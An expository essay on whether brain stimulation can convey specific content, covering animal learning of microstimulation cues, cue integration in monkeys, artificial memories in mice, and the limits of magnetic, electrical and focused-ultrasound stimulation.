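In the equation *z* = *CBu*, as the animal learns, its synapses change *C* until it suits the currents *u*, so the experimenter no longer has to find currents that suit the existing *C*. Learning changes *B* much less, which depends on where the electrodes and axons lie. If two stimuli produce the same activity, the animal cannot learn to tell them apart.

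### From a detectable event to a cue

Animals can learn to notice very unnatural disturbances in their brain activity. In *Optoception*, mice reported when researchers used light to activate or silence neurons of various types in various brain regions, and they could detect a single laser pulse. The researchers think the mice felt some change in their own state and learned to use it as a cue. The review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* notes that animals can also detect a single electrical pulse, but most experiments with artificial sensations require some training.

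Telling several stimuli apart is harder. According to the review *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces*, owl monkeys learned to distinguish four patterns of pulses delivered to the touch cortex. The patterns differed in timing or in the electrodes used, and they indicated whether food was behind the left or the right door.

*Auditory Cortical Activity after Intracortical Microstimulation and Its Role for Sensory Processing* (2009) examined what changes in the brain during such learning. Gerbils learned to respond differently to stimulation at two neighbouring sites in the auditory cortex while a grid of surface electrodes recorded activity. The current at the two sites activated largely overlapping areas. As the gerbils learned, new activity patterns appeared some time after each stimulus. They differed between the two sites and preceded correct responses. Most of the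 information was in tissue more than about 1.2 millimetres from the stimulating electrodes, beyond the direct spread of the evoked activity, so the meaning of the stimulus seems to have depended on a wide network that had learned to respond to it.

A monkey can also seek out such signals. *Active tactile exploration enabled by a brain-machine-brain interface* (O'Doherty, Lebedev and colleagues, 2011) describes two monkeys that moved a virtual hand over three identical-looking objects on a screen. A decoder translated activity in their motor cortex into the hand's movements. Whenever the hand touched an object, electrodes in the touch cortex delivered that object's "texture", a particular rhythm of pulses. The system alternated between recording and stimulating so that the pulses did not obscure the neural signals. Duke University, where the team worked, said at the time that one monkey needed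 four attempts and the other nine to learn to find the rewarded texture.

The monkeys controlled when each signal arrived, as people do when they run a finger over cloth. The experimenters called this "texture", but the task required only that the monkeys tell the rhythms apart, so it doesn't show that any of the rhythms felt like a surface.

A newer device delivers patterns over a much larger part of the cortex. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Patterned wireless transcranial optogenetics generates artificial perception*, implanted mice with a wireless array of small lights that shine through the skull onto genetically modified neurons. The mice learned to recognise particular patterns and act on them for a reward. The distance between the stimulated sites and the order in which they lit up predicted how well the mice could tell two patterns apart. This suggests that designers should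 use signals that differ on a large scale and not expect a brain to learn every difference.

### Eight electrodes that point to a target

The most informative experiment comes from *A learning–based approach to artificial sensory feedback leads to optimal integration* (2015). Dadarlat, O'Doherty and Sabes trained two macaques to reach for targets they could not see, while a mirror and a barrier hid the arm. The animals' only guidance was a signal for the direction and distance from the fingertip to the target, which changed continuously as the hand moved.

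The visual version of the signal was a field of about 600 moving dots. They drifted in the direction of the target and moved faster when it was farther away. The researchers could make the signal less reliable by letting some of the dots move at random. "Coherence" is the percentage of dots that moved in the target's direction.

The electrical version used eight of the 96 electrodes on an array in the touch cortex. The researchers arbitrarily assigned each electrode one of eight directions, 45 degrees apart. Each electrode pulsed faster when the target was closer to its assigned direction, and the distance to the target raised or lowered the rates on all eight together. In one monkey, the neurons near the array responded to touch on the shoulder, back, ear and side of the head, so their natural role did not indicate where to reach.

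The monkeys first learned the task with the dots alone. The researchers then paired the dots with pulses and gradually lowered the dots' coherence so that the pulses became more useful. Both monkeys came to do clearly better with the combination than with the dots alone, one after about 20,000 paired trials and the other after about 40,000. At 900 to 1,000 trials per session, this took about 22 and 40 sessions.

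Even then, the monkeys didn't start moving when they received only the pulses, apparently because they didn't realise the task was the same without dots. The researchers showed them a visible target and slowly dimmed it, and temporarily made the targets three times as wide. Eventually, both monkeys could use the pulses alone to reach unseen targets, about as well as they could with dots at 15% to 25% coherence.

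The monkeys judged direction well. The target's true direction explained 90% of the variation in one monkey's first movements and 95% in the other's, close to the figures for the clearest dots. Distance was harder to judge, with 11% to 49% of the variation explained, depending on the monkey and the part of the workspace. When a first movement missed, the next one usually headed from the hand's new position towards the target, so the monkeys were following the signal as it changed and had not just memorised a location at the start.

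### How the monkeys combined the two signals

Suppose vision gives an estimate of the target's direction with variance σ*ᵥ*², and stimulation gives another with variance σ*ₛ*². If both are right on average and their errors are independent, a weighted average with weight *w* on vision has the variance

*w*²σ*ᵥ*² + (1 − *w*)²σ*ₛ*²

This is smallest when *w* = σ*ₛ*²/(σ*ᵥ*² + σ*ₛ*²), so the more reliable cue gets more weight. The combined variance is then the product of the two variances divided by their sum:

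σ² = σ*ᵥ*²σ*ₛ*² / (σ*ᵥ*² + σ*ₛ*²)

In both monkeys, the variance of the first movement's direction was about three times as large with pulses alone as with the clearest dots, and about the same as with dots at 15% to 20% coherence. The table sets the variance for the clearest dots to 1. Its last row is a made-up case with very unreliable dots.

| Dots | Variance, dots alone | Variance, pulses alone | Best weight on the dots | Predicted variance, both |
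|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearest | 1 | 3 | 75% | 0.75 |
| 15–20% coherence | 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 |
| Very unreliable | 9 | 3 | 25% | 2.25 |

Combining the two cues helps most when they are equally good. It then halves the variance and reduces the typical error by 29%.

But some of the variance comes from the arm's imprecision rather than the senses, and a second cue can't reduce that part. In the extreme case, all the variance with the clearest dots would come from the arm. In the middle row, the variance with either cue alone would then be 1 unit from the arm plus 2 from the cue. Combining the cues would reduce those 2 units to 1, for a total of 2 instead of 1.5. Dadarlat and colleagues calculated both predictions from their measurements, and the monkeys' actual variance fell between them near the coherence used in training. At very high or low coherence, the monkeys did about as well as with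 the better cue alone.

One monkey's habitual errors provided a second test, because its reaches were off by different amounts with dots and with pulses. When it received both, its errors shifted smoothly from the pulse pattern to the dot pattern as the dots became clearer, and the weights matched the formula well. The other monkey's errors with dots and with pulses were too similar for a useful test.

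In UCSF's *Study Puts More Natural Movement for Artificial Limbs within Reach* (2014), senior author Philip Sabes takes this as evidence that the brain had learned to interpret the pulses through its usual mechanisms for combining senses. The results support him, since the monkeys weighted an invented signal by its reliability, much as people do with sight and touch. How the signal felt to them is unknown. It used eight electrodes but conveyed only a direction and a distance, which puts it on the second rung of the ladder of content.

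### Some signals and places work better than others

There are limits to which patterns of stimulation the brain can learn to interpret. In Abbasi, Lassagne and colleagues (2023), *Brain-machine interface learning is facilitated by specific patterning of distributed cortical feedback*, mice controlled a virtual cursor with neurons in the motor cortex, while patterns of light on the touch cortex signaled the cursor's position. The mice learned the task when the lit area moved smoothly across the cortex's map of the body but not when it jumped around, although a computer could have read the position just as easily from either signal.

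This result is compatible with the 2015 experiment. Each of the monkeys' electrodes was assigned an arbitrary direction, but a small movement of the hand always caused a small change in the pulse rates. The monkeys also had tens of thousands of trials and a visual version of the signal to learn from.

Learning also depends on where the pulses are delivered. In an early test with two monkeys, one learned within two weeks to follow instructions from pulses in the touch cortex as well as it followed vibrations on the hand. Pulses in the other monkey's posterior parietal cortex, an association area, were not effective. With only one monkey per area, the difference could have been due to the animal or the electrodes. *Injecting information in the cortical reach-to-grasp network* compared areas within each of two monkeys, using pulses on different electrodes to indicate which of four targets to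 reach for. The monkeys learned to use pulses in the ventral (lower) areas of the reach-to-grasp network, including one in the parietal cortex, but not in the dorsal (upper) areas.

Animals can learn to interpret stimulation in some cortical areas beyond the primary sensory ones. In this experiment, the stimulation conveyed one of four instructions, or at most 2 bits, and the monkeys already knew how to reach for each target.

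Learning to use stimulation can also impair normal vision. In 2010, Amy Ni and John Maunsell trained monkeys to detect current in the primary visual cortex. With practice, the monkeys could detect weaker currents, but they became worse at seeing ordinary visual stimuli in the matching part of the visual field. Retraining them on ordinary stimuli restored their vision but made the current harder to detect again. Apparently, downstream areas could not be equally sensitive to two very different patterns of activity from the same patch of cortex. This loss of vision would be a problem for sighted people but not for blind people.

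Practice also does not always make stimulation easier to detect. Repeated stimulation of the visual cortex quickly made other monkeys less sensitive to it.

### What works without training

Some stimulation is useful from the start. *Microstimulation in auditory cortex provides a substrate for detailed behaviors* tested rats that had already learned to discriminate natural stimuli. When the researchers replaced these stimuli with electrical pulses at different places in the auditory cortex, the rats could tell the pulses apart immediately, faster and more accurately than they had the natural stimuli. They also treated nearby sites as more alike than distant ones. The rats already knew the rules of the task, and the cortex's existing map let them apply those rules to the pulses without further training. The same is true of the monkeys that judged electrical "vibrations" or recognised letters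 made of phosphenes with little or no retraining.

The clearest human example is one of the Pittsburgh participants, who had arrays in his touch cortex and two more in his motor cortex that let him control a robot arm. In a study published in 2021, sensors in the robot's fingers measured force, and more force led to a stronger current through electrodes whose stimulation he felt in the corresponding part of his own hand.

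He had practised moving objects with the arm for about two years, almost always by sight alone. The researchers then tested him in four sessions with touch and four without. In each session he attempted nine tasks three times each, such as picking up a block or pouring water from one cup into another.

| | With touch | Without touch |
|---|---|---|
| Median score, out of 27 | 21 | 17 |
| Median time for a successful attempt | 10.2 s | 20.9 s |
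| Median time spent trying to grasp the object | 4.6 s | 13.3 s |
| Attempts finished in under 5 seconds, of 108 | 15 | 1 |

Touch made the participant faster but no more likely to succeed. Shorter grasping accounted for 88% of the time saved. The benefit appeared at once and disappeared when the researchers switched the touch off, so practice can't explain it. On days with touch, he was also no better at a separate control task without stimulation, which suggests that the benefit wasn't simply due to the decoder working better on those days.

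But he knew which sessions included touch, and may have moved more confidently for that reason. In a second task, he moved an object across a table as many times as he could in two minutes. He managed 17.8 transfers with touch and 15.8 without, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

From the stimulation, he could feel little more than that a finger had touched something and how hard. This was enough to help because it is hard to see whether a grip is firm, and he didn't have to learn what a feeling in the index finger meant. *Training‐Free Regulation of Grasping by Intracortical Tactile Feedback Designed via S1‐M1 Communication* applies the same idea to two macaques. The researchers first recorded how the touch cortex signals textures and loads to the motor cortex during a grasp, then based the stimulation on those recordings.

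### Do the sensations themselves change?

Learning to use a sensation does not necessarily change how it feels. In the human trials, the sensations stayed in place for years and showed little sign of becoming more natural with use.

The best test comes from stimulating nerves in the arm. In 2020, Max Ortiz-Catalan and colleagues reported on three amputees who had used a prosthetic hand with nerve electrodes in daily life for more than a year. Touching the prosthetic hand's sensor caused a feeling at a different place on the missing hand. The users could see where the sensor was touched, so their brains could have corrected the mismatch, but the feeling never moved. The study had only three participants and stimulated nerves rather than cortex, but it suggests that adults learn what a sensation indicates more readily than they change the sensation itself.

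Animals can also learn to distinguish artificial sensations from natural ones. *Creating new functional circuits for action via brain-machine interfaces* describes rats that had learned to respond when their whiskers moved. At first, they also responded to microstimulation, but they soon learned to tell the two apart. Responding to both at first doesn't prove that the two sensations feel the same, because an animal may do so until it has a reason not to.

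### Why learning takes thousands of trials

The brain has to relate the stimulation to something it already understands, which in the 2015 experiment was the visual signal. A common model of how it does this is Hebbian learning, in which a synapse grows stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. Moving dots activate downstream neurons that represent "target to the left". If the pulses for "left" always arrive at the same time as the dots, the stimulated neurons' synapses onto those downstream neurons grow stronger, until the pulses can activate them without the dots.

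On any one trial, many other neurons are also active, and most of the change in synapses is unrelated to the target. Over *n* trials, the useful part of the change grows in proportion to *n*, while the random part grows only with √*n*. If the useful part is a tenth as large as the random part on each trial, the two are equal after 100 trials. After 10,000, the useful part is ten times as large.

This works only if the mapping stays the same. If the signal for "left" changes on every trial, the useful changes in the brain cancel out. In Dadarlat's thesis, *Artificial Sensory Feedback for Neural Prostheses*, shifting the electrical signal randomly from trial to trial made the monkeys' estimates less precise. When the researchers shifted it consistently relative to vision, the monkeys learned to realign the two. An implant whose electrodes slowly deteriorate could remain useful, as long as the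 person has another sense to recalibrate it with.

Rewards can also teach an animal, but they provide less information. A drink after a correct choice between two options gives the animal at most one bit. The moving dots showed the monkeys the correct direction and distance throughout each reach. The monkeys showed signs of combining the cues before they could use the pulses alone, so Dadarlat and colleagues concluded that the monkeys probably learned much of what the pulses meant from their correlation with vision. Their experiment could not rule out learning from rewards or errors.

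The brain may learn nothing useful when stimulation changes its synapses without a task. In rats, weak stimulation enlarged the part of the auditory cortex that responded to certain frequencies but did not clearly make the rats better at telling frequencies apart.

Learned stimulation needs a teacher, which limits what it can convey at first. A person could learn that one pattern means "bridge" and another "closed" by reading the words while receiving the patterns. They have to learn these meanings by sight or hearing before the implant can convey them. Once the person knows the patterns, the implant could combine them into a sentence they have never read.

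### Learning a signal is different from receiving knowledge

A learned code of stimulation pulses could convey new facts, such as that the bridge is closed, much as a telegraph operator's clicks do. The pulses can be brief because the person already knows what bridges are, what it means for one to close, and how to combine the two ideas.

It is a different matter to give someone knowledge of French or the ability to follow a difficult proof. Neuroscientists think the brain stores such knowledge mainly in its synapses, in which neurons connect and how strongly. A simple model shows the difference:

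*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*Wx*(*t*) + *u*(*t*))

Here *x* is the activity of the neurons, *u* is the input from outside, the function *f* turns a neuron's total input into a firing rate, and *W* contains the strengths of all the synapses. A burst of stimulation changes *u* and, for a moment, *x*. When it ends, *W* again determines how the activity develops. To install knowledge, the stimulation would have to change *W* in a particular way.

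Stimulation can change *W* through Hebbian learning. If a burst causes activity *r* = *Bu*, each synapse changes in proportion to the activity of the two neurons it connects, so the whole change is

Δ*W* = η*rr*ᵀ = η*B*(*uu*ᵀ)*B*ᵀ

where η is the learning rate. With 100 electrodes, *uu*ᵀ is a symmetric table of 100 by 100 numbers, of which 5,050 can differ independently. However many bursts the experimenter delivers, the changes stay within 5,050 dimensions. The cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex held 150 million synapses, about 30,000 for each dimension.

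Real synapses also respond to the exact timing of spikes and to the brain's own activity, so stimulation could change them in more ways than this. But the experimenter would not control most of those changes and would not know which changes to aim for, since two people who understand the same proof have different neurons and wiring, and nobody can read the relevant *W* from either of them.

A proof may take up only a few pages, which is not much data, but those pages are enough only for a reader who already knows the language and the mathematics. That reader still has to work through the argument, and doing so changes synapses in their brain. An implant that delivered the pages through a learned code would be a new way to read them, and the person would still have to do this work.

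### Artificial memories in mice

Experiments on mice are the best counterexample, because they did create memories of things that had not happened. In 2013, Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues at MIT used mice with a genetic switch that made recently active neurons in the hippocampus sensitive to light. The experiment had three steps:

1. A mouse explored a harmless chamber, A. The switch tagged the neurons that were active there, and the researchers then turned the tagging off.
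2. In a different chamber, B, the mouse received mild electric shocks to its feet while light reactivated the neurons tagged in A.
3. Back in A, the mouse froze in fear, although nothing bad had ever happened to it there. It did not do so in a third chamber.

The mouse had learned to associate place A with the shocks in a single session, so learning from stimulation does not always take thousands of trials. The experiment also showed that reactivating a small set of neurons can stand in for being in a particular place, at least for learning to fear it. This content is more specific than anything electrodes have delivered to human association cortex.

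But the mouse's own brain, not the researchers, had composed the pattern for chamber A during a real visit, and the genetic switch recorded which neurons took part. The shocks were real too. The researchers added a link between these two separate experiences, and the mouse's synapses formed that link. They could not have used this method to give the mouse a memory of a chamber it had never visited.

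A 2019 experiment by Gisella Vetere and colleagues in Toronto came closer to creating a memory without experience. They used light to activate the nerve fibres in mice's noses that respond to one odour, while stimulating a brain pathway that signals something unpleasant. The mice later avoided the real odour, although they had neither smelled it before nor received a shock. When the researchers stimulated a reward pathway instead, mice sought the odour out.

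This counts as writing a new memory, and the researchers chose its content. They could do so because they knew where to stimulate for both the odour and the outcome. The fibres for the odour are genetically identifiable and meet at fixed points in the brain, and every mouse has pathways for good and bad outcomes. The resulting memory was a single association, "this smell is bad", between elements that evolution had already supplied. Nobody has found a comparable place to stimulate for an idea such as "prime number".

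A 2015 finding complicates the claim that synaptic strengths store knowledge. Tomás Ryan and colleagues at MIT trained mice to fear a chamber, then gave them a drug that blocked protein production. The synapses of the tagged neurons did not strengthen as usual, and the mice seemed to have forgotten the chamber. Yet when light reactivated those neurons, the mice froze. Ryan's team concluded that the memory may lie in which neurons connect to one another, while stronger synapses allow natural recall. If so, installing new knowledge would require building particular connections, which would be at least as hard as adjusting their strengths.

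## Can focused ultrasound or other noninvasive methods deliver specific content?

Most of the experiments so far needed an opening in the skull, and some also needed foreign genes. Few healthy people would accept either, so several laboratories and companies hope to reach neurons from outside the head. They can use magnetic pulses, weak electric currents (including a variant called temporal interference), or focused ultrasound. Ultrasound is the most spatially precise of these, but its focus still usually covers far more neurons than a microelectrode pulse reaches.

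### Magnetic pulses, one bit at a time

In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a researcher holds a coil against the scalp and sends a brief surge of current through it. The changing magnetic field passes through bone almost unhindered and induces an electric field of roughly 100 volts per metre in the cortex below, enough to make axons fire. *Transcranial focused ultrasound stimulation of human primary visual cortex* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2016) reports that the affected area is centimetres wide.

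A magnetic pulse over the visual cortex can produce a phosphene. The coil also clicks and taps the scalp, so researchers have to check that people aren't just reporting what they expect. *Characterization of Visual Percepts Evoked by Noninvasive Stimulation* did this by sometimes tilting the coil so that it clicked without inducing much current in the brain, and sometimes pulsing places that produce no phosphenes. It also left at least 5 to 10 seconds between pulses, partly to keep the effects from building up.

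In three experiments, researchers have used such phosphenes to send messages from one brain to another. In 2014, Carles Grau and colleagues sent the words "hola" and "ciao" from India to France. They wrote each letter as five binary digits and repeated every word seven times, which made 140 bits per word. The sender signaled each bit by imagining moving either the hands or the feet, and scalp electrodes detected which. In France, a robot held the coil over the recipient's visual cortex at one of two angles. One angle produced a phosphene, meaning 1, and the other produced none, meaning 0. The link carried about two bits per minute.

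Andrea Stocco and colleagues (2015) had five pairs of people play a guessing game in which a phosphene meant "yes". The guessers found the right object in 72% of real games and 18% of control games. In the same team's 2019 experiment, called BrainNet, two people advised a third whether to rotate a falling block in a game like Tetris. Five groups of three got it right 81% of the time.

The pulses in all three experiments conveyed only a detectable event, the simplest kind of content. The words and answers came from a code agreed on beforehand. At one pulse every five seconds, such a link could carry at most 12 bits per minute, much slower than a flashing lamp could send the same code.

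### Currents through the scalp

Weak-current devices pass one or two milliamperes between electrodes on the scalp. Much of the current never enters the skull, and the field in the cortex seldom exceeds 1 volt per metre, about a hundredth of what a magnetic pulse produces. This field shifts a neuron's membrane voltage by a few tenths of a millivolt at most, while a resting neuron needs a shift of about 15 millivolts to fire. The current can therefore make spikes slightly more or less likely, but it can't impose a pattern of spikes. People sometimes see flickering light during stimulation, mostly because some current reaches the retina.

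It is uncertain whether noninvasive stimulation can change even a person's general performance. In *No effects of the theta-frequency transcranial electrical stimulation*, Ociepka, Chinta and colleagues (2024) applied a 2-milliampere current, alternating 5.5 times per second, over the frontal or parietal cortex of 62 young adults for 20 minutes. Stimulating either area did not improve their scores on tests of memory, attention or reasoning about relations, compared with a sham session.

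Temporal interference is an attempt to stimulate deeper tissue. Two pairs of electrodes deliver currents at slightly different frequencies, such as 2,000 and 2,010 hertz, both too fast for neurons to follow well. Where the two fields overlap, their combined strength rises and falls ten times per second, and neurons may respond to this slower beat. If the fields point the same way and have strengths *E*₁ and *E*₂, the combined strength varies between *E*₁ + *E*₂ and |*E*₁ − *E*₂|, a range of twice the weaker field. The beat is therefore strongest where the weaker of the two fields is strongest, which can be deep inside the head.

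Nir Grossman and colleagues used temporal interference in 2017 to evoke different movements in mice without moving the electrodes. A human head is much larger, so the fields are weaker and spread over more tissue. In *Ultrasound system for precise neuromodulation of human deep brain circuits* (2025), Martin, Roberts and colleagues group temporal interference with the diffuse current methods and consider it poorly suited to precise targeting.

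### How sound waves act on neurons

Ultrasound is sound too high-pitched for people to hear. To stimulate the brain, researchers mostly use frequencies between about 250 and 650 kilohertz. A curved transducer on the head sends out waves that arrive in step at one spot, where the pressure is highest. Stimulation uses much lower intensities than the focused ultrasound surgeons use to destroy tissue with heat.

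Nobody knows exactly how ultrasound changes neurons' activity. Freeman, Odegaard and colleagues review several explanations in *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception* (2025). In the best supported one, ultrasound strains the neuron's membrane, which opens mechanically sensitive proteins called ion channels and lets ions flow through them. The resulting change in voltage then opens the voltage-sensitive channels that produce spikes. Early work suggested that ultrasound could open the voltage-sensitive channels directly, but later studies often found that they respond only after the mechanically sensitive channels have opened.

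Other proposals are that tiny gas pockets form between the membrane's two layers, or that axons bend, which redistributes the electric charge in their membranes. Astrocytes also respond, taking in calcium and releasing a chemical that excites neighbouring neurons. Heating is unlikely to be the main cause, because neurons in a dish respond even when their temperature hardly changes. Several of these mechanisms may operate together.

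An experimenter can't reliably predict whether a given burst of ultrasound will excite or suppress a patch of cortex. *Ultrasound neuromodulation hypotheses on the directionality of effects and community resource* pooled 52 experiments from 47 studies in healthy people. It found only statistical trends linking settings such as intensity and the share of time the beam is on to whether brain function was enhanced or suppressed.

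Timing is a further problem. Ion channels take about a millisecond to open or close, so they respond to a burst of ultrasound as a whole rather than to its individual waves. Few studies have measured how quickly neurons can follow one burst after another. Freeman's group compares ultrasound to deep brain stimulation, which changes the overall state of a network, rather than to a cochlear implant, which imitates rapidly changing firing rates. In one monkey experiment, 40 seconds of ultrasound altered the connections between brain areas for more than an hour. Such lasting effects may help in treating depression, but in a communication channel, traces of one message would remain when the next arrived.

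### How small can the focus get?

A wave's length is its speed divided by its frequency. Sound travels through soft tissue at about 1,500 metres per second, so at 500 kilohertz the wavelength λ is 3 millimetres. If the transducer has a diameter *D* and focuses at a distance *F*, the focus measures roughly

width ≈ λ*F*/*D*, length ≈ 7λ(*F*/*D*)²

*An open-source framework for predicting ultrasound neuromodulation* (2026) describes a widely used 500-kilohertz device with a diameter of 64 millimetres and a focal distance of 63. The formulas give it a focus 3 millimetres wide and about 20 long. With a somewhat shorter length of 15 millimetres, the focus is a cigar-shaped ellipsoid with a volume of

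π/6 × 3 × 3 × 15 ≈ 70 cubic millimetres

The cortex is only about 3 millimetres thick, so a beam that enters it at a right angle has much of its focus in the white matter or above the surface. The part inside the cortex would be about 21 cubic millimetres and hold at least 340,000 neurons, over 40 times the largest estimate for a 60-microampere pulse from a microelectrode. If the whole focus were in cortex, it would hold 1.1 million neurons at the density of the human temporal sample and 1.8 million at the higher estimate.

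A cortical column is about 0.2 millimetres wide, so a 3-millimetre spot covers about 225 of them. In the primary visual cortex, these include columns for every edge orientation. The beam would affect all of them at once, much as a large surface electrode does.

Higher frequencies give a smaller focus, but bone absorbs them more strongly. Freeman and colleagues put the loss at about 20 decibels per centimetre of skull for every megahertz. The values in the table are calculated from this figure for 6 millimetres of bone, on the assumption that the shape of the focus stays the same.

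| Frequency | Wavelength | Volume of the focus | Loss in bone | Intensity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 MHz | 6 mm | 570 mm³ | 3 dB | 50% |
| 0.5 MHz | 3 mm | 70 mm³ | 6 dB | 25% |
| 1 MHz | 1.5 mm | 9 mm³ | 12 dB | 6% |
| 2 MHz | 0.75 mm | 1 mm³ | 24 dB | 0.4% |
| 15 MHz | 0.1 mm | 0.003 mm³ | 180 dB | practically none |

At 500 kilohertz, this agrees with the device above, whose pressure falls from 1.0 to about 0.5 megapascals across the skull. Halving the pressure cuts the intensity to a quarter. Real losses can be larger because bone also reflects and scatters sound. In Lee and colleagues' simulations of 19 volunteers' heads at 270 kilohertz, only 18% of the intensity passed through the skull on average.

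The skull also bends the waves, so they no longer arrive in step. An array of many small transducers can correct for this by driving each element with its own delay, calculated from a scan of the person's skull. An array that surrounds much of the head also makes *F*/*D* small, which shortens and narrows the focus. Martin and colleagues built a 256-element helmet that operates at 555 kilohertz. Its focus is 1.3 millimetres wide and 3.4 millimetres long, with a volume of 3 cubic millimetres. That volume of cortex would still contain about 48,000 neurons.

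The ultrasound focus is about half a wavelength wide, which is close to the physical limit, so adding more elements would hardly narrow it. Matching a 0.2-millimetre column would require a frequency of about 3.75 megahertz. At that frequency, 6 millimetres of bone lets through only 0.003% of the intensity. Although higher frequencies concentrate the energy better, the transducers would still need about 140 times the power they need at 500 kilohertz to reach the same intensity at the focus, and the bone would turn most of that power into heat.

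The helmet also has practical drawbacks. Participants had their heads shaved and wore a custom-made mask inside an MRI scanner while warm water filled the space around the head. Each time they came back, the target had shifted by 1.5 millimetres on average, more than the width of the focus, and the software had to adjust the beam. The helmet works best deep in the brain. When it is aimed at the surface of the cortex, many elements send sound into the skull at a steep angle, and the bone reflects more of it. Switching those elements off would widen the focus. *Transcranial FUS Therapy and Monitoring using Nonlinear Acoustics* (2026) adds that such arrays are extremely expensive and that their electronics limit the number of elements.

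Surgeons could instead replace a piece of skull with a window that lets ultrasound through. This would make megahertz frequencies practical without putting anything into the brain, but it would no longer be noninvasive.

### What people have felt

One of the first human experiments, by Wynn Legon and colleagues in 2014, aimed half-second trains of 500-kilohertz ultrasound at the touch cortex. In this crossover study, the same people received both real and sham stimulation. *Neuromodulation effects of low-intensity transcranial focused ultrasound in human*, a review, reports that ultrasound weakened the brain's electrical response to a nerve stimulus at the wrist but made people better at telling touches apart. The effects on brain activity had a spatial resolution of about a centimetre or less, according to *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound (tFUS) and Transcranial Unfocused Ultrasound (tUS)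 Neuromodulation*. The ultrasound changed how the brain processed external touches but did not supply any content itself.

Ultrasound can also produce sensations by itself. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2015, *Image-Guided Transcranial Focused Ultrasound Stimulates Human Primary Somatosensory Cortex*) found that volunteers felt touch on the hand opposite the stimulated side of the brain, in the most precise cases on a single finger. That reaches the second rung of the ladder, a location. But the sensations are unreliable. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023, *Transcranial focused ultrasound stimulation of cortical and thalamic somatosensory areas in human*) recorded a brain response in every participant, but some of them felt nothing.

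In the 2016 experiment on the visual cortex, 11 of 19 people repeatedly saw phosphenes while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Two saw them a few times and six not at all, and nobody reported any in the sham sessions. Most described a colourless, shapeless brightening that lasted about a second. It spread across the entire visual field and did not follow the visual cortex's map of that field, whereas the blind woman in the 1968 study had seen small spots in fixed places.

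The focus was 3 millimetres wide and 17 long, so it should have covered only a small part of the map. Freeman and colleagues suggest that imperfect focusing explains the diffuse light. In the simulations, the peak missed the target by 3.3 millimetres on average and by 16 in the worst case. But people who saw phosphenes had not received more intense or better-aimed ultrasound than people who didn't, so something else must also matter.

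### Hearing the device

Some apparent effects of ultrasound on the brain were caused by subjects hearing the stimulation. The waves themselves are inaudible, but many experimenters switch the beam on and off about 1,000 times per second, which makes a faint tone that reaches the inner ear through the skull. Braun, Blackmore and colleagues studied this tone in 18 people and found that another sound could mask it (*Transcranial ultrasound stimulation in humans is associated with an auditory confound*, 2020).

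*Auditory confounds can drive online effects of transcranial ultrasonic stimulation in humans* (Kop, Shamli Oghli and colleagues, 2024) re-examined one of the most reproducible findings from ultrasound stimulation in humans. Half a second of ultrasound over the motor cortex makes the hand muscles twitch less in response to a magnetic pulse, and researchers had taken this to mean that ultrasound inhibits the motor cortex. The team ran four experiments across three institutions, each with 12 to 27 participants. The twitches shrank, but they also shrank when the beam was aimed at the face area in the other hemisphere or at white matter, and when participants heard only the sound. More intense ultrasound did not shrink the twitches further, but a longer sound did.

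Kop and colleagues concluded that the sound had acted as a cue that made people briefly hold back movement. In an exploratory analysis, they also found tentative signs that ultrasound at the right place changed how much the twitches varied from trial to trial.

Their result does not explain away all the earlier work. Legon's experiment used the same pulse rate of 1,000 per second, but a sound would not normally affect only about a centimetre of cortex. The sham sessions in the 2016 experiment were silent, so participants could have heard when the beam was on. A tone doesn't usually make people see light, but they may have used it as a cue for when to look for some. The brain scans also showed activity in the upper temporal lobe, where the auditory cortex is. People may also feel the device on the skin, and *Parameter optimisation for mitigating somatosensory confounds during transcranial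 ultrasonic stimulation* tested different settings to try to reduce that sensation.

### The most precise human studies

Newer studies therefore compare the target with a second site in the same brain, where the device sounds and feels much the same. Martin and colleagues aimed their ultrasound helmet at the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay of about 80 cubic millimetres that passes signals from the eyes to the visual cortex. Seven people watched a flickering checkerboard in a scanner and received a 300-millisecond burst every three seconds during half the blocks. During those blocks, the checkerboard evoked more activity in the visual cortex on the stimulated side, while activity on the other side did not change significantly. In three participants, the researchers also aimed at another nucleus about 23 millimetres away, and this did not increase activity in the visual cortex.

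A second experiment, with four people, applied different bursts to the same target and had the opposite result. Eighty seconds of these short bursts reduced the visual cortex's response for at least 40 minutes.

In *Dose-dependent ultrasound neuromodulation of the human brain*, Kop, Mohammadjavadi and colleagues (2026) stimulated the same relay in 24 adults. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which site was active. The response to a visual stimulus increased in the relay and in the part of the visual cortex on the same side that receives signals from the stimulated spot. The researchers also used MRI to measure how far the ultrasound pushed the tissue. People whose tissue moved more showed a larger effect, but the intensity estimated by a computer model did not predict the size of the effect. Experimenters can use this MRI measurement to adjust the dose for each person.

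These two studies are the best demonstrations that ultrasound can act on a chosen place in a human brain. In principle, raising activity in one part of the visual map could show a person where something is. But both studies measured how strongly the brain responded to a checkerboard already in view, and neither used ultrasound to make people see something that wasn't there.

In other recent studies, ultrasound changed people's state. *Transcranial Ultrasound Stimulation as an Emerging Treatment for Substance use Disorder* cites an experiment with 26 people in which ultrasound to the nucleus accumbens, deep in the brain, affected how they learned from rewards. *Targeting central thalamus with transcranial ultrasound reduces arousal in healthy volunteers* describes another such effect. Both effects could matter for treatment, but they don't convey a message.

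### Four smells

The most specific content anyone has reported from ultrasound comes from an informal self-experiment. *We Induced Smells With Ultrasound* describes how a small team aimed a 300-kilohertz beam from the forehead down towards the olfactory bulb, the brain's first relay for smell. Two members experienced smells of fresh air, old fruit peels, ozone or a campfire, depending on where the beam pointed. In a filmed test, one member chose where to aim the beam and another named the smells while loud music covered the sound of the device.

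If this holds up, an experimenter could send one of four recognisable messages, or 2 bits, without any training. But the evidence is thin, because the two people knew which smells to expect and nobody recorded activity in the bulb. The beam may instead have acted on the nose's receptor cells, which lie just below the bulb. A test with a dozen strangers who had not heard about the smells would be easy to run and much more convincing.

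Human noses have about 400 types of smell receptor, and a language model can summarise the meaning of a paragraph in a few hundred numbers. The team also suggests that, with control over all 400 types, a person could learn to smell what a paragraph means, though they call this speculative. An adult's olfactory bulb has a volume of about 60 cubic millimetres, so each of 400 separate targets would have only 0.15 cubic millimetres, far less than the volume of any ultrasound focus that passes through the skull.

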